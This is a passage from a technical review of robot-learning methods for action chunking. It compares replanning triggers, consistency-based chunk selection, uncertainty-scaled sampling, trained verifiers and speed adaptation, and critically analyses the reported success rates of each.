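| 0.88 | 30 | 15.2 | 82.75% |
| 0.89 | 25 | 13.4 | 85.65% |
| 0.90 | 20 | 12.8 | 94.65% |
| 0.91 | 15 | 9.7 | 89.45% |
| 0.92 | 10 | 7.6 | 88.30% |

Moving from 0.90 by 0.01 in either direction lowers the score by between 5 and 9 points. At 0.91, PAV makes about as many queries as $h=10$ and scores only 2 points higher. The jump between 0.89 and 0.90 is especially odd because the average $h$ hardly changes. The result for 0.90 comes from the main experiment, so a difference between runs may explain some of the jump.

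PAV's sensitivity to its threshold also makes it harder to tell which of its parts matter. A version that scores the actions directly, without predicting the future, reached 84.55%, and a version that predicts general-purpose image features reached 87.00%. Kim and colleagues conclude that the prediction and the policy's own features both help. But the full method drops to the same range when its threshold is slightly off, so the other two versions may have scored lower only because they needed a different threshold.

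### Watching for the expected change

PAV, CA3C and A3 all choose $h$ before the robot moves, so none of them can respond if a person then pushes a cube aside just as the gripper is about to close on it. *VLA-Corrector* (Pan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) compares expected and observed images during the motion, as CheckVLA does, but also uses the difference to steer the next plan.

1. **Predict the change.** A network with about 40 million parameters takes the current image features and the current action, and predicts how the features will change over the next few steps. Pan and colleagues trained it on the demonstrations, using the policy's own image encoder.
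2. **Measure the mismatch.** The score is $E=1-\cos(\Delta^{\text{exp}},\Delta^{\text{obs}})$, where $\Delta^{\text{exp}}$ is the expected change in the features and $\Delta^{\text{obs}}$ the observed one. It is 0 if they point in the same direction and 1 if they are unrelated.
3. **Wait for it to persist.** The alarm threshold is the median of the last 15 scores plus three times their typical distance from the median. If recent scores lie around 0.10 and typically differ from it by 0.02, the threshold is 0.16. When the cube moves, the score might jump to 0.4. Five high scores in a row trigger an interruption, so a single glitch in the image does not. At ten commands a second, this takes about 0.4 seconds from the first high score.
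4. **Cut the chunk.** The robot discards the remaining actions.
5. **Steer the new plan.** While the policy generates the next chunk, the program adjusts the velocity $v$ at each step:

$$v'=v-\eta\,\nabla_v\Big[1-\cos\big(M(z,\hat a),\ \Delta^{\text{exp}}-\Delta^{\text{obs}}\big)\Big].$$

Here $M$ is the network from the first step, $z$ the current features, $\hat a$ the current guess of the new chunk's first action, and $\eta$ the steering strength. The adjustment steers the policy toward a first action whose predicted effect makes up for the missing change. It applies only to this query and adds 11 milliseconds to the usual 232.

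On a real six-jointed arm, Pan and colleagues moved the object or its target once per trial, just before the robot grasped, released or inserted something. With the corrector, success over 60 trials rose from 40.0% to 68.3%. It rose from 56.7% to 73.3% on precise alignment tasks and from 70.0% to 78.3% on ordinary picking and placing, where nobody interfered. The gain was largest when the object or target moved, which fits the method's purpose. But they compared the corrector only with the same policy without it, so a shorter fixed $h$ might have achieved some of the gain.

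A larger simulated experiment on MetaWorld, a suite of 50 tasks for one robot arm, separates the effect of timing from the effect of steering. It compared four versions that queried the policy about equally often, with 2,500 trials each.

| When the robot replans | Steering | Success |
|---|---|---|
| At regular intervals | None | 61.3% |
| When the images drift from the prediction | None | 62.4% |
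| When the images drift from the prediction | Random direction | 61.9% |
| When the images drift from the prediction | Toward the missing change | 67.1% |

Replanning at the right moment made almost no difference by itself, while steering added nearly 5 points. The timing result seems to conflict with CheckVLA, where a trigger based on mismatch raised success to 31.5%, from 27.6% with replanning at regular intervals, using about the same number of queries. The tasks differ, and CheckVLA's trigger is more elaborate because it learns from failed trials which patterns of mismatch matter.

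It is also unclear why steering would help after somebody moves the cube. The robot predicted the missing change for the scene it expected, so the correction may point toward the cube's old position. The real trials did not include a version without steering, so they don't show whether steering helped.

### When the predictor shares the policy's blind spots

A predictor often learns from the same data as the policy, so it can share the policy's mistakes. In LIBERO-PRO, policies reached for a bottle of salad dressing that was no longer there. A world model trained on the original scenes could predict that all three of CA3C's chunks will lift the bottle, and the robot would then commit to a long grasp where there is no bottle. Li and colleagues acknowledge that an inaccurate world model can produce such false agreement. When they widened the range of starting positions on LIBERO by 3 to 9 cm,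 CA3C raised the success rate of $\pi_{0.5}$ from 78.9% to 82.5% and that of GR00T N1.7 from 50.5% to 52.3%. With 400 trials each, both gains could be due to chance, and most of the failures remained.

PAV and VLA-Corrector are closer still to the policy, because they read its internal features. If the policy's encoder represents an unfamiliar object as a familiar one, the checking network receives the same error. Pan and colleagues also tested what happens when the corrector's training data come from elsewhere. On MetaWorld, a corrector trained on LIBERO raised success from 48.7% to only 51.8%, compared with 58.7% for one trained on MetaWorld. (For what appears to be the same MetaWorld setup, they report 64.35% in another comparison and don't explain the difference.)

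Methods that check during the motion have some protection that CA3C and PAV lack, because they can detect a wrong prediction by comparing it with new images. If the world model predicts that the bottle will rise and the gripper comes up empty, the large mismatch triggers an interruption. An unreliable predictor therefore mainly causes needless replanning. VLA-Corrector's moving threshold weakens this protection, since a mismatch that builds up slowly raises the threshold along with the score.

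Liu and colleagues measured how often CheckVLA failed to catch disturbances in time and how often it intervened needlessly. They left one type of disturbance at a time, such as sudden pushes or moved objects, out of all the training data and then tested on that type. The share of disturbances caught in time fell by 7 to 10 points, from 76–80% to 69–71%. Harmless changes, such as camera jitter or a briefly hidden object, raised needless interventions from 4.8% to 6.5% of successful trials. A version trained without harmless changes intervened needlessly in 14.8%. All these tests used one simulator, with disturbances that its designers had chosen.

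## How does a policy choose among sampled trajectories by consistency?

The obvious way to stop the arm from switching between sides of the post is to choose the sampled chunk that agrees best with the current plan. If that plan goes left, the arm can take a new image at every step ($h=1$) and still stay on the left, because the rule favors samples that continue left.

### Averaging overlapping chunks

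The oldest way to keep successive plans together is to average them. ACT can query its network at every step, so many overlapping chunks contain a prediction for the same moment. Zhao and colleagues take a weighted average of these predictions, with weights

$$w_i=e^{-mi},$$

where $i=0$ is the oldest prediction and a larger $m$ makes the newer ones count for less. Even with $m=0$, the newest of 100 overlapping predictions has only 1% of the weight, so the arm moves smoothly but responds slowly to a new image.

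Averaging works only if the predictions are slight variations of one plan. Suppose four chunks predict where the arm will be when it reaches the post. The two older ones put it 8 cm to the left of the center line, and the two newer ones put it 8 cm to the right. With $m=0.1$, the weights are 1, 0.90, 0.82 and 0.74, and the average position is 0.8 cm to the left, so the arm hits the post even though every chunk avoids it.

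ACT mostly avoids this problem because it doesn't sample when the robot runs. During training, an extra variable captures differences in style between demonstrations, but Zhao and colleagues set it to zero at run time, so similar images give similar chunks. In their simulated tasks, averaging raised ACT's success by 3.3 points. Diffusion and flow policies do sample, so two successive chunks can easily follow different routes.

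### Selecting a chunk with Bidirectional Decoding

Liu and colleagues built Bidirectional Decoding on their analysis of long and short chunks. The method selects one sample instead of blending several, and it repeats five steps for every action.

1. The trained policy draws $N=16$ chunks. A weaker policy, usually an early checkpoint of the same network, draws another 16.
2. A backward loss measures how far each new chunk $a$ departs from the previously selected chunk $\hat a$ over the steps they share:

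$$L_B(a)=\sum_{k=0}^{H-2}\rho^k\,\|a_k-\hat a_{k+1}\|.$$

3. The three chunks with the smallest backward loss in each group become references. The strong references are written $a^+$ and the weak ones $a^-$.
4. A forward loss rewards chunks that lie close to the strong references and far from the weak ones:

$$L_F(a)=\frac1N\Big(\sum_{a^+}\sum_k\|a_k-a_k^+\|-\sum_{a^-}\sum_k\|a_k-a_k^-\|\Big).$$

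5. The robot selects the trained policy's chunk with the smallest $L_B+L_F$, executes its first action and keeps the rest for the next comparison.

Liu and colleagues set $\rho=0.5$, so the first four shared actions carry about 94% of the weight in the backward loss. Two plans that differ only after those actions therefore get almost the same backward loss. The forward loss does not discount later actions. It is based on the assumption that further training moved the policy closer to the demonstrator, so a good chunk should differ from the weak policy's output.

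A small example has four samples, three references per group and two future positions. The arm is passing to the left of the post, and its previous plan puts it 4 cm and then 5 cm to the left. Somebody has just nudged the post toward the arm, so most new samples swing wider. The three weak references all put it at 3 cm and then 4 cm.

| Sample | Next two positions, cm to the left | $L_B$ | $L_F$ | Sum |
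|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4, 5 | 0 | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| B | 4.5, 6 | 1.00 | −2.00 | −1.00 |
| C | 5, 6.5 | 1.75 | −2.50 | −0.75 |
| D | −4, −5 | 13.00 | 2.50 | 15.50 |

Using the backward loss alone, the policy would select A, which repeats the old plan. Using the sum, it selects B, which swings wider on the same side, and nearly rules out D, which would send the arm back across the post.

### How much of the loss does consistency recover?

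Liu and colleagues first tested the method on seven simulated tasks, using a diffusion policy that replanned at every step ($h=1$). Selection raised success by a relative 32% over a single random sample, and by 46% when they also averaged successive chunks. The baseline was weak, however, because this kind of policy performs poorly at $h=1$. On the simplest Robomimic task, lifting a cube, the robot succeeded in only 12% of trials with a single sample, compared with 58% with selection.

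The T-pushing task with noisy arm movements allows a fairer comparison because it includes chunks executed open loop. The table gives VQ-BeT's success rates in percent.

| Execution | No noise | Moderate noise | Strong noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open loop, one sample | 64.0 | 26.9 | 13.0 |
| Replanning at every step, one sample | 48.9 | 38.3 | 29.5 |
| Same, with averaging | 52.6 | 35.7 | 18.4 |
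| Same, selected by backward loss only | 52.7 | 42.0 | 29.4 |
| Same, selected by both losses | 54.4 | 45.3 | 31.7 |

Under noise, the full method does better than anything else in the table. Without noise, it recovers only 5.5 of the 15.1 points that the robot loses by replanning at every step. Either switching between plans explains at most part of that loss, or 16 samples are too few to prevent it. The first explanation fits Lazzati and colleagues' finding that chunks help mostly for reasons other than commitment.

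Averaging successive chunks helps a little without noise but does serious harm under strong noise. Liu and colleagues attribute the harm to averaging chunks that follow different strategies. An averaged plan also responds more slowly, which could contribute because a shaken arm needs quick corrections.

The extra samples add fairly little time. On an Nvidia A5000 graphics card, a query took 13.2 milliseconds with one sample, 25.2 with eight and 26.8 with 32. The success rate rose from 49.1% to 52.9% with eight samples and 54.4% with 32.

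Liu and colleagues also ran two tasks on real arms, with 20 trials per method and condition. In one, the robot had to drop an object into a cup that a person was slowly moving, and with selection it did about as well as when the cup was still. In the other, it had to grasp a cup that someone was pulling along on a string. Selection succeeded at least twice as often as open-loop execution, replanning with single samples, or averaging. No early checkpoint was available for that policy, so selection used only the backward loss and the strong references.

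### Generating a consistent continuation

Selection works only if at least one sample continues the current plan. If 5% of a policy's samples do so, 16 draws have only a 56% chance of including one. A flow policy can instead steer generation toward a chunk that fits the current plan. Black, Galliker and Levine (2025) introduced this as real-time chunking in *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies*, mainly to let the robot move while it computes.

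If a query takes $d$ control steps, the robot executes $d$ more actions of the old chunk before the new one arrives. A new chunk that chose the other side of the post would then cause a violent jump. Real-time chunking therefore treats those $d$ actions as fixed and fills in the rest to match, much as image software fills in a missing part of a photograph. At each generation step it changes the velocity $v$ to

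$$v'=v+w(\tau)\,(Y-\hat A)^{\top}\operatorname{diag}(W)\,\frac{\partial \hat A}{\partial A^\tau},\qquad w(\tau)=\min\Big(\beta,\ \frac{\tau^2+(1-\tau)^2}{\tau(1-\tau)}\Big).$$

$Y$ is what remains of the old chunk, $\hat A=A^\tau+(1-\tau)v$ is the network's current guess of the finished chunk, and $W$ sets how strongly each action has to match. The fraction is infinite at $\tau=0$, so the cap $\beta$ keeps the generation stable. Counting actions from zero, the weights are

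$$W_i=\begin{cases}1 & i<d\\[2pt] c_i\,\dfrac{e^{c_i}-1}{e-1} & d\le i<H-h\\[4pt] 0 & i\ge H-h\end{cases}\qquad c_i=\frac{H-h-i}{H-h-d+1}.$$

With $H=16$, $h=5$ and $d=4$, the first four actions have weight 1. The next seven have weights of 0.71, 0.49, 0.32, 0.19, 0.10, 0.04 and 0.01, and the last five are unconstrained. Black and colleagues found that fixing only the first $d$ actions worked somewhat worse, especially when $d$ was small, because the policy could still switch strategy in the new chunk.

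They built twelve simulated tasks that involve throwing, catching and balancing, added noise to the actions, and ran 2,048 trials for each data point. Real-time chunking beat Bidirectional Decoding by a margin that grew with the delay, even though Bidirectional Decoding sampled 64 chunks per query. Averaging did poorly even without delay. With a fixed delay of one step, only real-time chunking and Bidirectional Decoding kept improving as $h$ shrank and replanning became more frequent. This supports Liu and colleagues' expectation that frequent replanning does little harm if the plans stay consistent. However, the demonstrations favored that outcome because they probably contained several strategies: they came from six expert policies per task, with one picked at random for each run.

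Black and colleagues ran 480 trials of six tasks on real two-armed robots, including lighting a candle with a match and folding laundry. They measured how much of a task the robot completed per unit of time. Real-time chunking scored highest at every delay, and its lead was statistically significant with 100 or 200 milliseconds of added delay. At those delays, averaging made the arms oscillate so strongly that they triggered the robot's protective stop. Real-time chunking also finished tasks sooner than a robot that paused for each query, even after Black and colleagues subtracted the pauses. The trials did not include a robot that moved while computing and simply switched to each new chunk, so only the simulations isolate the effect of consistency.

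The steering increases the time per query from 76 milliseconds for the plain policy to 97. Black, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Training-Time Action Conditioning for Efficient Real-Time Chunking*, removed this extra time by moving the work into training. They give the network the first $d$ actions of a demonstrated chunk without noise and train it to generate only the rest, with $d$ varying at random. At run time the network receives the old chunk's next $d$ actions and continues from them. In the same simulated tasks, this version did better than steering at delays of two steps or more, and very slightly worse at shorter ones. On two real tasks, building a cardboard box and making espresso, the two versions performed about equally well, but the total delay was 108 milliseconds with the trained version and 135 with steering.

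The trained version uses only the next $d$ actions. If these lead straight toward the post, they don't show which side the old plan would have taken, so the new chunk may take the other. *Action-Prior Denoising for Smooth Real-Time Chunking* (2026) addresses this by adding a window of softly weighted actions after the fixed ones.

### Consistent but wrong plans

A rule that favors agreement with the previous plan does so even when that plan is bad. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this risk for the backward loss and added the forward loss partly to counter it. In the example with the nudged post, the forward loss countered it by changing the choice from A to B.

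The forward loss can correct details of a plan, but it can hardly change the strategy, because the references are the samples closest to the old plan. Suppose the old plan goes left, the left side is then completely blocked, and three quarters of the trained policy's samples now go right. At least three of the 16 samples will still go left about 80% of the time, and all the strong references will then be on the left. A sample that goes right is far from these references and, if the weak policy also still offers the left route, about equally far from the weak ones. The two distances nearly cancel, as they did for sample D, so the backward loss determines the choice and a sample toward the blocked side is selected.

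The measurements support the more modest claim. Averaged over the three noise levels, success was 38.9% with one random sample, 41.4% with the backward loss and 43.8% with both losses. The 2.4-point gain from adding the forward loss is not much larger than the spreads Liu and colleagues report for those last two averages, 1.2 and 1.4 points. The evidence is clearest under strong noise, where the backward loss alone gave no benefit and adding the forward loss raised success from 29.4% to 31.7%, with spreads of 0.5 and 0.3 points. However, neither the noise test nor the moving-cup test blocks the robot's chosen route. Noise shakes the arm off a route that remains valid, and the slowly moving cup requires a series of small adjustments. The tests therefore show that the forward loss can help a robot update its plan, but they don't show that it can help the robot abandon one.

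The formula for real-time chunking provides a different safeguard. The derivative $\partial\hat A/\partial A^\tau$ is also what DUAC uses to measure how undecided the policy still is. When a new image leaves only one plausible chunk, this derivative is close to zero and the old plan has almost no influence. In theory, a robot with a perfectly trained network therefore sticks to its plan only while that plan remains plausible under the policy. Black and colleagues did not test this by making a plan fail.

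The safeguard does not help when the policy itself is wrong. In the LIBERO-PRO scene with the missing bottle, all 16 samples might reach for the same empty spot and match the previous plan perfectly. An early checkpoint trained on the same scenes would probably reach there too, but less precisely. The forward loss would then be lowest for the samples that reach most accurately for the missing bottle.

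### Sampling more widely when uncertain

*SCALE* (Choi, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) takes nearly the opposite approach and has the policy explore more when its uncertainty is higher. It applies to VLAs that output actions as tokens. For each component of an action, the network assigns a probability to every token in a fixed list, and the robot normally executes the most probable one. SCALE instead draws a token at random, with a temperature that rises with uncertainty. A temperature near zero almost always gives the most probable token, and raising it makes the other tokens more likely to be drawn.

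The uncertainty score compares the network's distribution $p$ with two extremes, one that puts nearly all its probability on the top token and one that is uniform:

$$u=D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q_{\text{certain}})-D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q_{\text{uniform}}),\qquad T=\frac{T_0}{1+e^{-u}}.$$

$D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ, and $T_0$ is the maximum temperature. Choi and colleagues present $u$ as a combination of the overall spread of $p$ and the confidence in the top token. Written out for $V$ tokens, however, it is

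$$u=(1-p_{\max})\ln\frac{V-1}{\epsilon}-p_{\max}\ln(1-\epsilon)-\ln V,$$

where $\epsilon$ is the small probability that the "certain" extreme leaves for all the other tokens. The score therefore depends only on the top token's probability, $p_{\max}$. With $V=256$ and $\epsilon=0.01$, for example, the temperature is 1% of its maximum when $p_{\max}$ is 0.9, 39% when it is 0.5 and 93% when it is 0.2.

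SCALE also broadens the image encoder's attention when uncertainty rises above its recent average. On LIBERO, wider sampling and broader attention together raised the success rate of OpenVLA, an openly available VLA, from 75.7% to 81.5%, while the best conventional sampling method reached 77.2%. On the Long suite, success rose from 52.7% to 63.3% with both changes, to 58.0% with wider sampling alone and to 56.0% with broader attention alone. Choi and colleagues chose their settings on that suite, and the gains on the other three were smaller, between 3 and 5 points.

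Using $p_{\max}$ directly as the uncertainty signal gave only 56.0% success on Long. The score contains no information beyond $p_{\max}$, so apart from chance, the 7-point difference must come from the shape of the curve that turns probability into temperature. The tuning therefore matters more than the theory behind the score.

On a real arm, with 24 trials per task, SCALE raised OpenVLA's success rate from 36.1% to 55.6% on three familiar tasks and from 22.9% to 39.6% on two tasks with new objects. In one trial with $\pi_0$-FAST, a token-based relative of $\pi_0$, taking the most probable actions drove the gripper into a bowl, while with SCALE the arm took a higher path that cleared it. Choosing among samples by consistency could have kept the arm on the path into the bowl.

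### Letting a trained verifier choose

Wider sampling makes it more likely that a good action is among the candidates, and a verifier is meant to identify it. In *RoboMonkey*, Kwok, Agia and colleagues (2025) trained a seven-billion-parameter network to score actions for a given image and instruction. They built 20 million training comparisons automatically by sampling pairs of actions from a policy and marking which was closer to the demonstrator's action. At run time, the policy samples a few actions, and a program fits a bell curve to their shifts and rotations and chooses the gripper's state by majority vote. The program then draws many candidates from the curve, and the robot executes the one with the highest score.

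The verifier doesn't compare candidates with the previous plan, so it can pick one that changes the route. If half of the sampled actions go left and half go right, the bell curve is centered between them, so many candidates head for the post and the verifier has to reject them.

RoboMonkey raised OpenVLA's success by 9 points to 47.5% on four simulated tasks, and by 25 points on real tasks with unfamiliar objects or instructions. With 40 real trials per method, the margin of error on the 25-point gain could be as large as 22 points. The robot made only about 1.5 decisions per second on an Nvidia H100 graphics card. A poor verifier can also reduce success. When Kwok and colleagues paired OpenVLA with V-GPS, an earlier verifier, it did worse in simulation than OpenVLA alone.

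Kwok and colleagues also measured how much a perfect verifier could achieve. Picking whichever of 10,000 candidates was closest to the demonstrator's recorded action reduced OpenVLA's error by 59%. So the policy's candidates often include much better actions than the one it would normally execute, at least in scenes like those in the training data. A consistency rule isn't designed to find these actions, because it selects the sample most like the last one.

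### When no sample is good

If each sample has a probability $p$ of being good, the probability that at least one of $N$ samples is good is $1-(1-p)^N$. With $p=10\%$ and 16 samples this is 81%, but with $p=0$ it is zero for any $N$. Choi and colleagues' results come close to this limit on a LIBERO-PRO test in which objects swap places. OpenVLA succeeded in 0.0% of trials whether it took its most probable actions, used any of three conventional sampling methods or used SCALE. For $\pi_0$-FAST, SCALE raised success from 2.2% to 3.4%.

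A robot can sometimes escape such a situation by giving the policy a different subgoal, which changes the distribution it samples from. *Hierarchical Vision Language Action Model Using Success and Failure Demonstrations* (Park, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) adds a planner that builds a tree of possible subgoals before the robot moves. The planner estimates each branch's chance of success from both successful and failed demonstrations, and a policy based on $\pi_0$ carries out the best branch. In an extension, a monitor measures the variance within each action chunk. When the variance is high, the monitor lowers the current branch's score and the robot switches to the second-best plan. In one trial, the variance rose while the robot was pushing a box aside to make room in a drawer, so it lifted the box onto the table instead.

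With switching, the success rate at packing a drawer that contained unfamiliar objects rose from 67.5% to 74.0%, compared with 57.5% for $\pi_0$ alone. Each version would need roughly 370 trials to clearly distinguish a gain of 6.5 points from chance. Park and colleagues set the variance threshold by hand for this task and compared switching only with never switching. Switching at random moments might also have helped, if the second plan was often nearly as good as the first.

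## Does slowing down when uncertain help?

A robot that is unsure of its plan can carry it out gently. Researchers use "slowing down" for three different things. The robot can follow the same path at lower speed. It can pause on purpose while the computer spends longer on the next chunk. It can also stop repeatedly as a side effect of replanning often and waiting for each new chunk.

### Making collisions gentler

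Kahn, Villaflor and colleagues (2017), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Collision Avoidance*, tested the idea on a small quadrotor and a model car that learned by trial and error to avoid obstacles. A network $f$ predicts from a camera image whether a planned sequence of controls will end in a collision. They trained several copies on different random resamples of the data and switched off random units in each copy at every evaluation. Disagreement among the copies estimates epistemic uncertainty. The planner then minimizes

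$$C=C_{\text{task}}+\tilde P\,\lambda_{\text{coll}}\|v\|^2,\qquad \tilde P=L\Big(\mathbb{E}[f]+\lambda_{\text{std}}\sqrt{\operatorname{Var}[f]}\Big).$$

Here $L$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability, $v$ is the robot's velocity, $\lambda_{\text{coll}}$ sets the weight of collisions, and $\lambda_{\text{std}}$ sets the degree of caution. Suppose the average output is −3, which means a 5% chance of collision, and $\lambda_{\text{std}}=1$. The pessimistic probability $\tilde P$ is 8% if the outputs have a standard deviation of 0.5, and 27% if the standard deviation is 2. With a task cost equal to the squared difference from a target speed of 1.6 m/s and $\lambda_{\text{coll}}=10$, the speeds that minimize the total cost are about 0.9 and 0.4 m/s, respectively.

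In simulation, Kahn and colleagues also replaced the uncertainty term with a constant. Small constants did not make training safer, and a large one did so only by making the quadrotor far too slow. The uncertainty estimate therefore contained information about the surroundings. With the uncertainty term, the real quadrotor had substantially fewer collisions, especially at high speed, but took longer to approach its target speed. The car had 13% fewer crashes above 0.6 m/s. After training, it avoided collisions in almost 70% of runs with or without the uncertainty term.

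Slowing down made the car's crashes during training gentler but did not make the trained car more reliable. The method also relies on failures being worse at higher speeds, whereas a gripper that closes a centimeter to the side of a mug misses it at any speed.

### Where fast robots return to normal speed

Research on speed in learned manipulation is mostly about making robots faster, because policies copy the slow pace of people steering robots by remote control. *VOLT* (2026) reports that simply skipping actions makes a policy miss critical ones, such as aligning two grippers. Several methods therefore speed up only where it seems safe.

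Ranawaka Arachchige, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *SAIL*, use a flag $k_t$ that is 1 for critical actions and 0 otherwise. It comes either from the complexity of the path, which the policy learns to recognize from labeled demonstrations, or from a planned opening or closing of the gripper. Each action takes its demonstrated duration multiplied by

$$c_t=k_t\,c^{\text{slow}}+(1-k_t)\,c^{\text{fast}},\qquad c^{\text{fast}}<c^{\text{slow}}\le 1.$$

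If SAIL multiplies action durations by 1 near a grasp and by 0.2 elsewhere, an action that took 50 milliseconds in the demonstration still takes 50 near the grasp but only 10 elsewhere. In a simulated precision task, fitting a square nut onto a peg, SAIL reached 86% success at 1.18 times the demonstrated speed, while a uniformly accelerated policy reached 55% at 2.2 times that speed. In 70 real trials, ten on each of seven tasks, SAIL succeeded 48 times and the accelerated policy 34 times. SAIL also uses a more precise controller and smoother transitions between chunks, so these comparisons don't isolate the effect of adaptive speed. Removing only adaptive speed lowered simulated success by up to 31%.

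Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Realtime-VLA V2*, ran a shirt-folding policy at one, two and three times its normal speed. At high speed a human operator had to intervene far more often, mostly while the robot folded the sleeves. They first considered a network that predicts the probability of failure at each speed, so that the robot could pick the fastest speed with an acceptable risk. But they had too few recorded runs to avoid overfitting, early failures at high speed kept the robot from reaching later stages, and the threshold for acceptable risk was hard to choose.

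Instead, they gave the operator a throttle to speed the robot up when the motion looks safe and slow it down when a failure seems likely. A network learns to reproduce these choices, and the next day's operator starts from the learned speeds and tries to improve on them. The robot's slowing therefore reflects a person's uncertainty rather than the policy's. The robot came close to human speed on three tasks, one of which required fitting parts with a margin of about 0.2 mm, but Yang and colleagues give no success rates.

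In *DemoSpeedup*, Guo, Xue and colleagues (2025) use the policy's uncertainty only to prepare training data. They train a policy at normal speed, sample its actions at every frame of the demonstrations and calculate their entropy. A clustering program labels low-entropy stretches as precise and the rest as casual. In most tasks, they keep every second action in precise stretches and every fourth in casual ones, then train a new policy on the shortened demonstrations.

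The table averages their results for two policies, ACT and a diffusion policy, on two simulated two-armed tasks.

| Speed of the demonstrations | Success | Steps in successful trials |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 43.8% | 364 |
| 2× throughout | 50.5% | 202 |
| 3× throughout | 24.3% | 149 |
| 2× or 4×, chosen by entropy | 53.5% | 149 |

At the same average trial length, choosing the speed by entropy more than doubled success compared with a uniform 3×. Entropy therefore does identify stretches that tolerate speed. Most of the gain over the original demonstrations also appeared with a uniform 2×, perhaps because a shorter task gives the policy fewer chances to err. Over eleven simulated tasks, ACT's success rose from 70% to 74%. (The paper's own averages, 77% and 82%, appear to divide the sum of eleven rates by ten.)

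### Is high entropy a sign of freedom or of trouble?

Guo and colleagues take high entropy to mean that many actions would work, so the robot can move faster. Liang and colleagues respond to it by shortening the chunk so that the robot takes a new observation sooner. *Control-Aware Command Generation for Asynchronous Control and Action Inference with Vision-Based Policies* (Osa and Ota, 2026) reverses Guo and colleagues' rule for speed. The robot compares the actions that successive chunks predict for the same moment, then skips an action to move faster when their variance is low and moves at normal speed when it is high.

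Guo's and Osa's groups both used ACT but measured different things. Guo and colleagues draw ACT's extra variable for demonstration style at random, so their entropy includes the variety among demonstrators. Demonstrators may reach for a cube along many paths but grip it in much the same way. Osa and Ota leave the variable at zero, as is usual, so their predictions differ because the images have changed, and high variance means that newer images have altered the plan.

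The same distinction helps explain why Feng and colleagues found low variance during predictable motion and higher variance around contact. DVAC follows one chunk through the last steps of its generation and largely leaves out the other chunks the policy could have generated. A reach through open air can have high entropy because many paths are possible, even when there is little doubt about how to continue along any one of them.

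Guo and colleagues measure entropy only on frames from the demonstrations, where a wide spread mostly means that several different actions would work. In an unfamiliar scene, the same spread may mean that the demonstrations don't show what to do. A robot that applied their rule while performing a task could therefore speed up when it should not.

When entropy is high, a robot can therefore move faster if the scene is familiar and every sampled path is good. It should be cautious if the scene is unfamiliar, or if the samples disagree about something that must be exact. Twenty paths that spread over 5 cm are harmless above an empty table but dangerous beside a row of glasses. The entropy can be the same in both cases, so the robot needs other information to choose its speed.

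### When the world does not slow down too

If a robot follows the same path at $\alpha$ times the speed, its velocities change by a factor of $\alpha$ and its accelerations by $\alpha^2$. At half speed, the forces needed to accelerate the arm and its load are a quarter as large, but gravity stays the same. When objects rest on a table and move only when the robot moves them, the result depends mainly on the path, so slowing down mostly makes the task take longer.

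When momentum matters, success depends on the robot's speed. In one of SAIL's simulated tasks, a fast arm sometimes threw a can out of the workspace. Moving too slowly can also cause failure. Yang and colleagues found that a shirt's sleeves slip unless the robot folds them at a specific speed. Osa and Ota observed that slow grasps left a pen loose in the gripper, so the robot failed to pass it to its other hand.

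Slowing down can also reduce success when the objects don't move. Hu, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *FreeSpeed*, slowed a real robot by splitting each action into smaller ones. Over four tasks, such as placing a peach on a plate, success fell from 93.8% at normal speed to 82.5% at a requested speed of 0.5×, 66.2% at 0.3× and 55.0% at 0.2×. They attribute the drop to distribution shift, because the robot sees more closely spaced views than in training and its later predictions drift. In simulation at half speed, average success over ten tasks fell from 89% to 84%, although one task improved from 64% to 82%.

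Their own method slows the robot most where the planned path is straight. Where the path turns sharply, mostly during grasping and placing, it brings the robot back toward its original speed. The method succeeded in 90.0% of real trials at an actual speed of 0.40×, compared with 66.2% for uniform slowing at 0.37×. Slowing less at these delicate moments may help because the demonstrators had probably already slowed down there, and the policy may work best at the pace it learned.

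Slowness does more harm when objects are moving. Li and colleagues tested reactions with cubes on a conveyor belt moving at up to 5 cm/s. On the fast belt, raising the rate from 20 to 30 actions per second increased the successes of ABPolicy, which joins successive chunks into a smooth curve, from 2 of 15 trials (13%) to 14 of 15 (93%), a difference too large to be chance. FASTER, which sends the first actions of a chunk before the rest is ready, improved from 0 to 5 successes.

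Li and colleagues explain that at the higher rate the robot finishes the same chunk sooner, so the cube has less time to move away. If the robot executes nine actions per chunk, the cube travels 2.3 cm in that time at 20 actions per second and 1.5 cm at 30. The higher rate may also have made the task more like the demonstrations, which covered only stationary, slow and medium belts. At 30 actions per second, a 5 cm/s belt moves as far per action as a 3.3 cm/s belt does at the original 20. Slowing to 10 actions per second would have the opposite effect, with the belt moving as far per action as a 10 cm/s belt does at 20.

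Guo and colleagues saw a similar effect when they doubled the speed of their belt. With the accelerated demonstrations, ACT's successes in 30 trials rose from 2 to 16 and the diffusion policy's from 7 to 27. Both experiments made the robot faster regardless of uncertainty, so they show that speed helps on moving belts but do not test a rule for slowing down. Other tasks leave no time to slow down. In *Running VLAs at Real-time Speed*, Ma, Zhou and colleagues (2025) had a robot catch a falling pen, which required it to react within about 200 milliseconds, the time an object takes to fall 20 cm from rest.

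### Waiting for the computer

A deliberate pause gives the computer time to improve the plan without changing how fast the robot moves. For example, *SUREFlow* (2026) runs extra refinement steps on the parts of an action that its policy predicts to be uncertain. The computer can also use the time to draw more samples. The extra computation can correct a bad path, but the target may move while the robot stands still.

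Frequent replanning can cause such pauses unintentionally. Suppose a query takes 0.3 seconds and the robot waits for it. At 20 actions per second, the robot stands still for 27% of the time with $h=16$ and for 60% with $h=4$. A rule that shortens chunks when the policy is uncertain therefore also slows the robot down, and a test on real hardware can confound the effect of shorter chunks with that of the added pauses.

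Osa and Ota measured these waits with a version of OpenVLA on a pen-storage task. The robot spent 18.5 seconds of a 68-second trial waiting, but less than 0.8 seconds when it computed the next chunk while moving. It succeeded in 8 of 10 trials either way. With ACT on the same task, success rose from 30% with waiting to 63% without, an increase Osa and Ota attribute to faster, firmer grasps. Waiting also lowered success on Li and colleagues' belt, where policies that waited succeeded in 20% of trials at $h=10$, compared with 60–75% for methods that computed while moving.

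### How much direct evidence is there?

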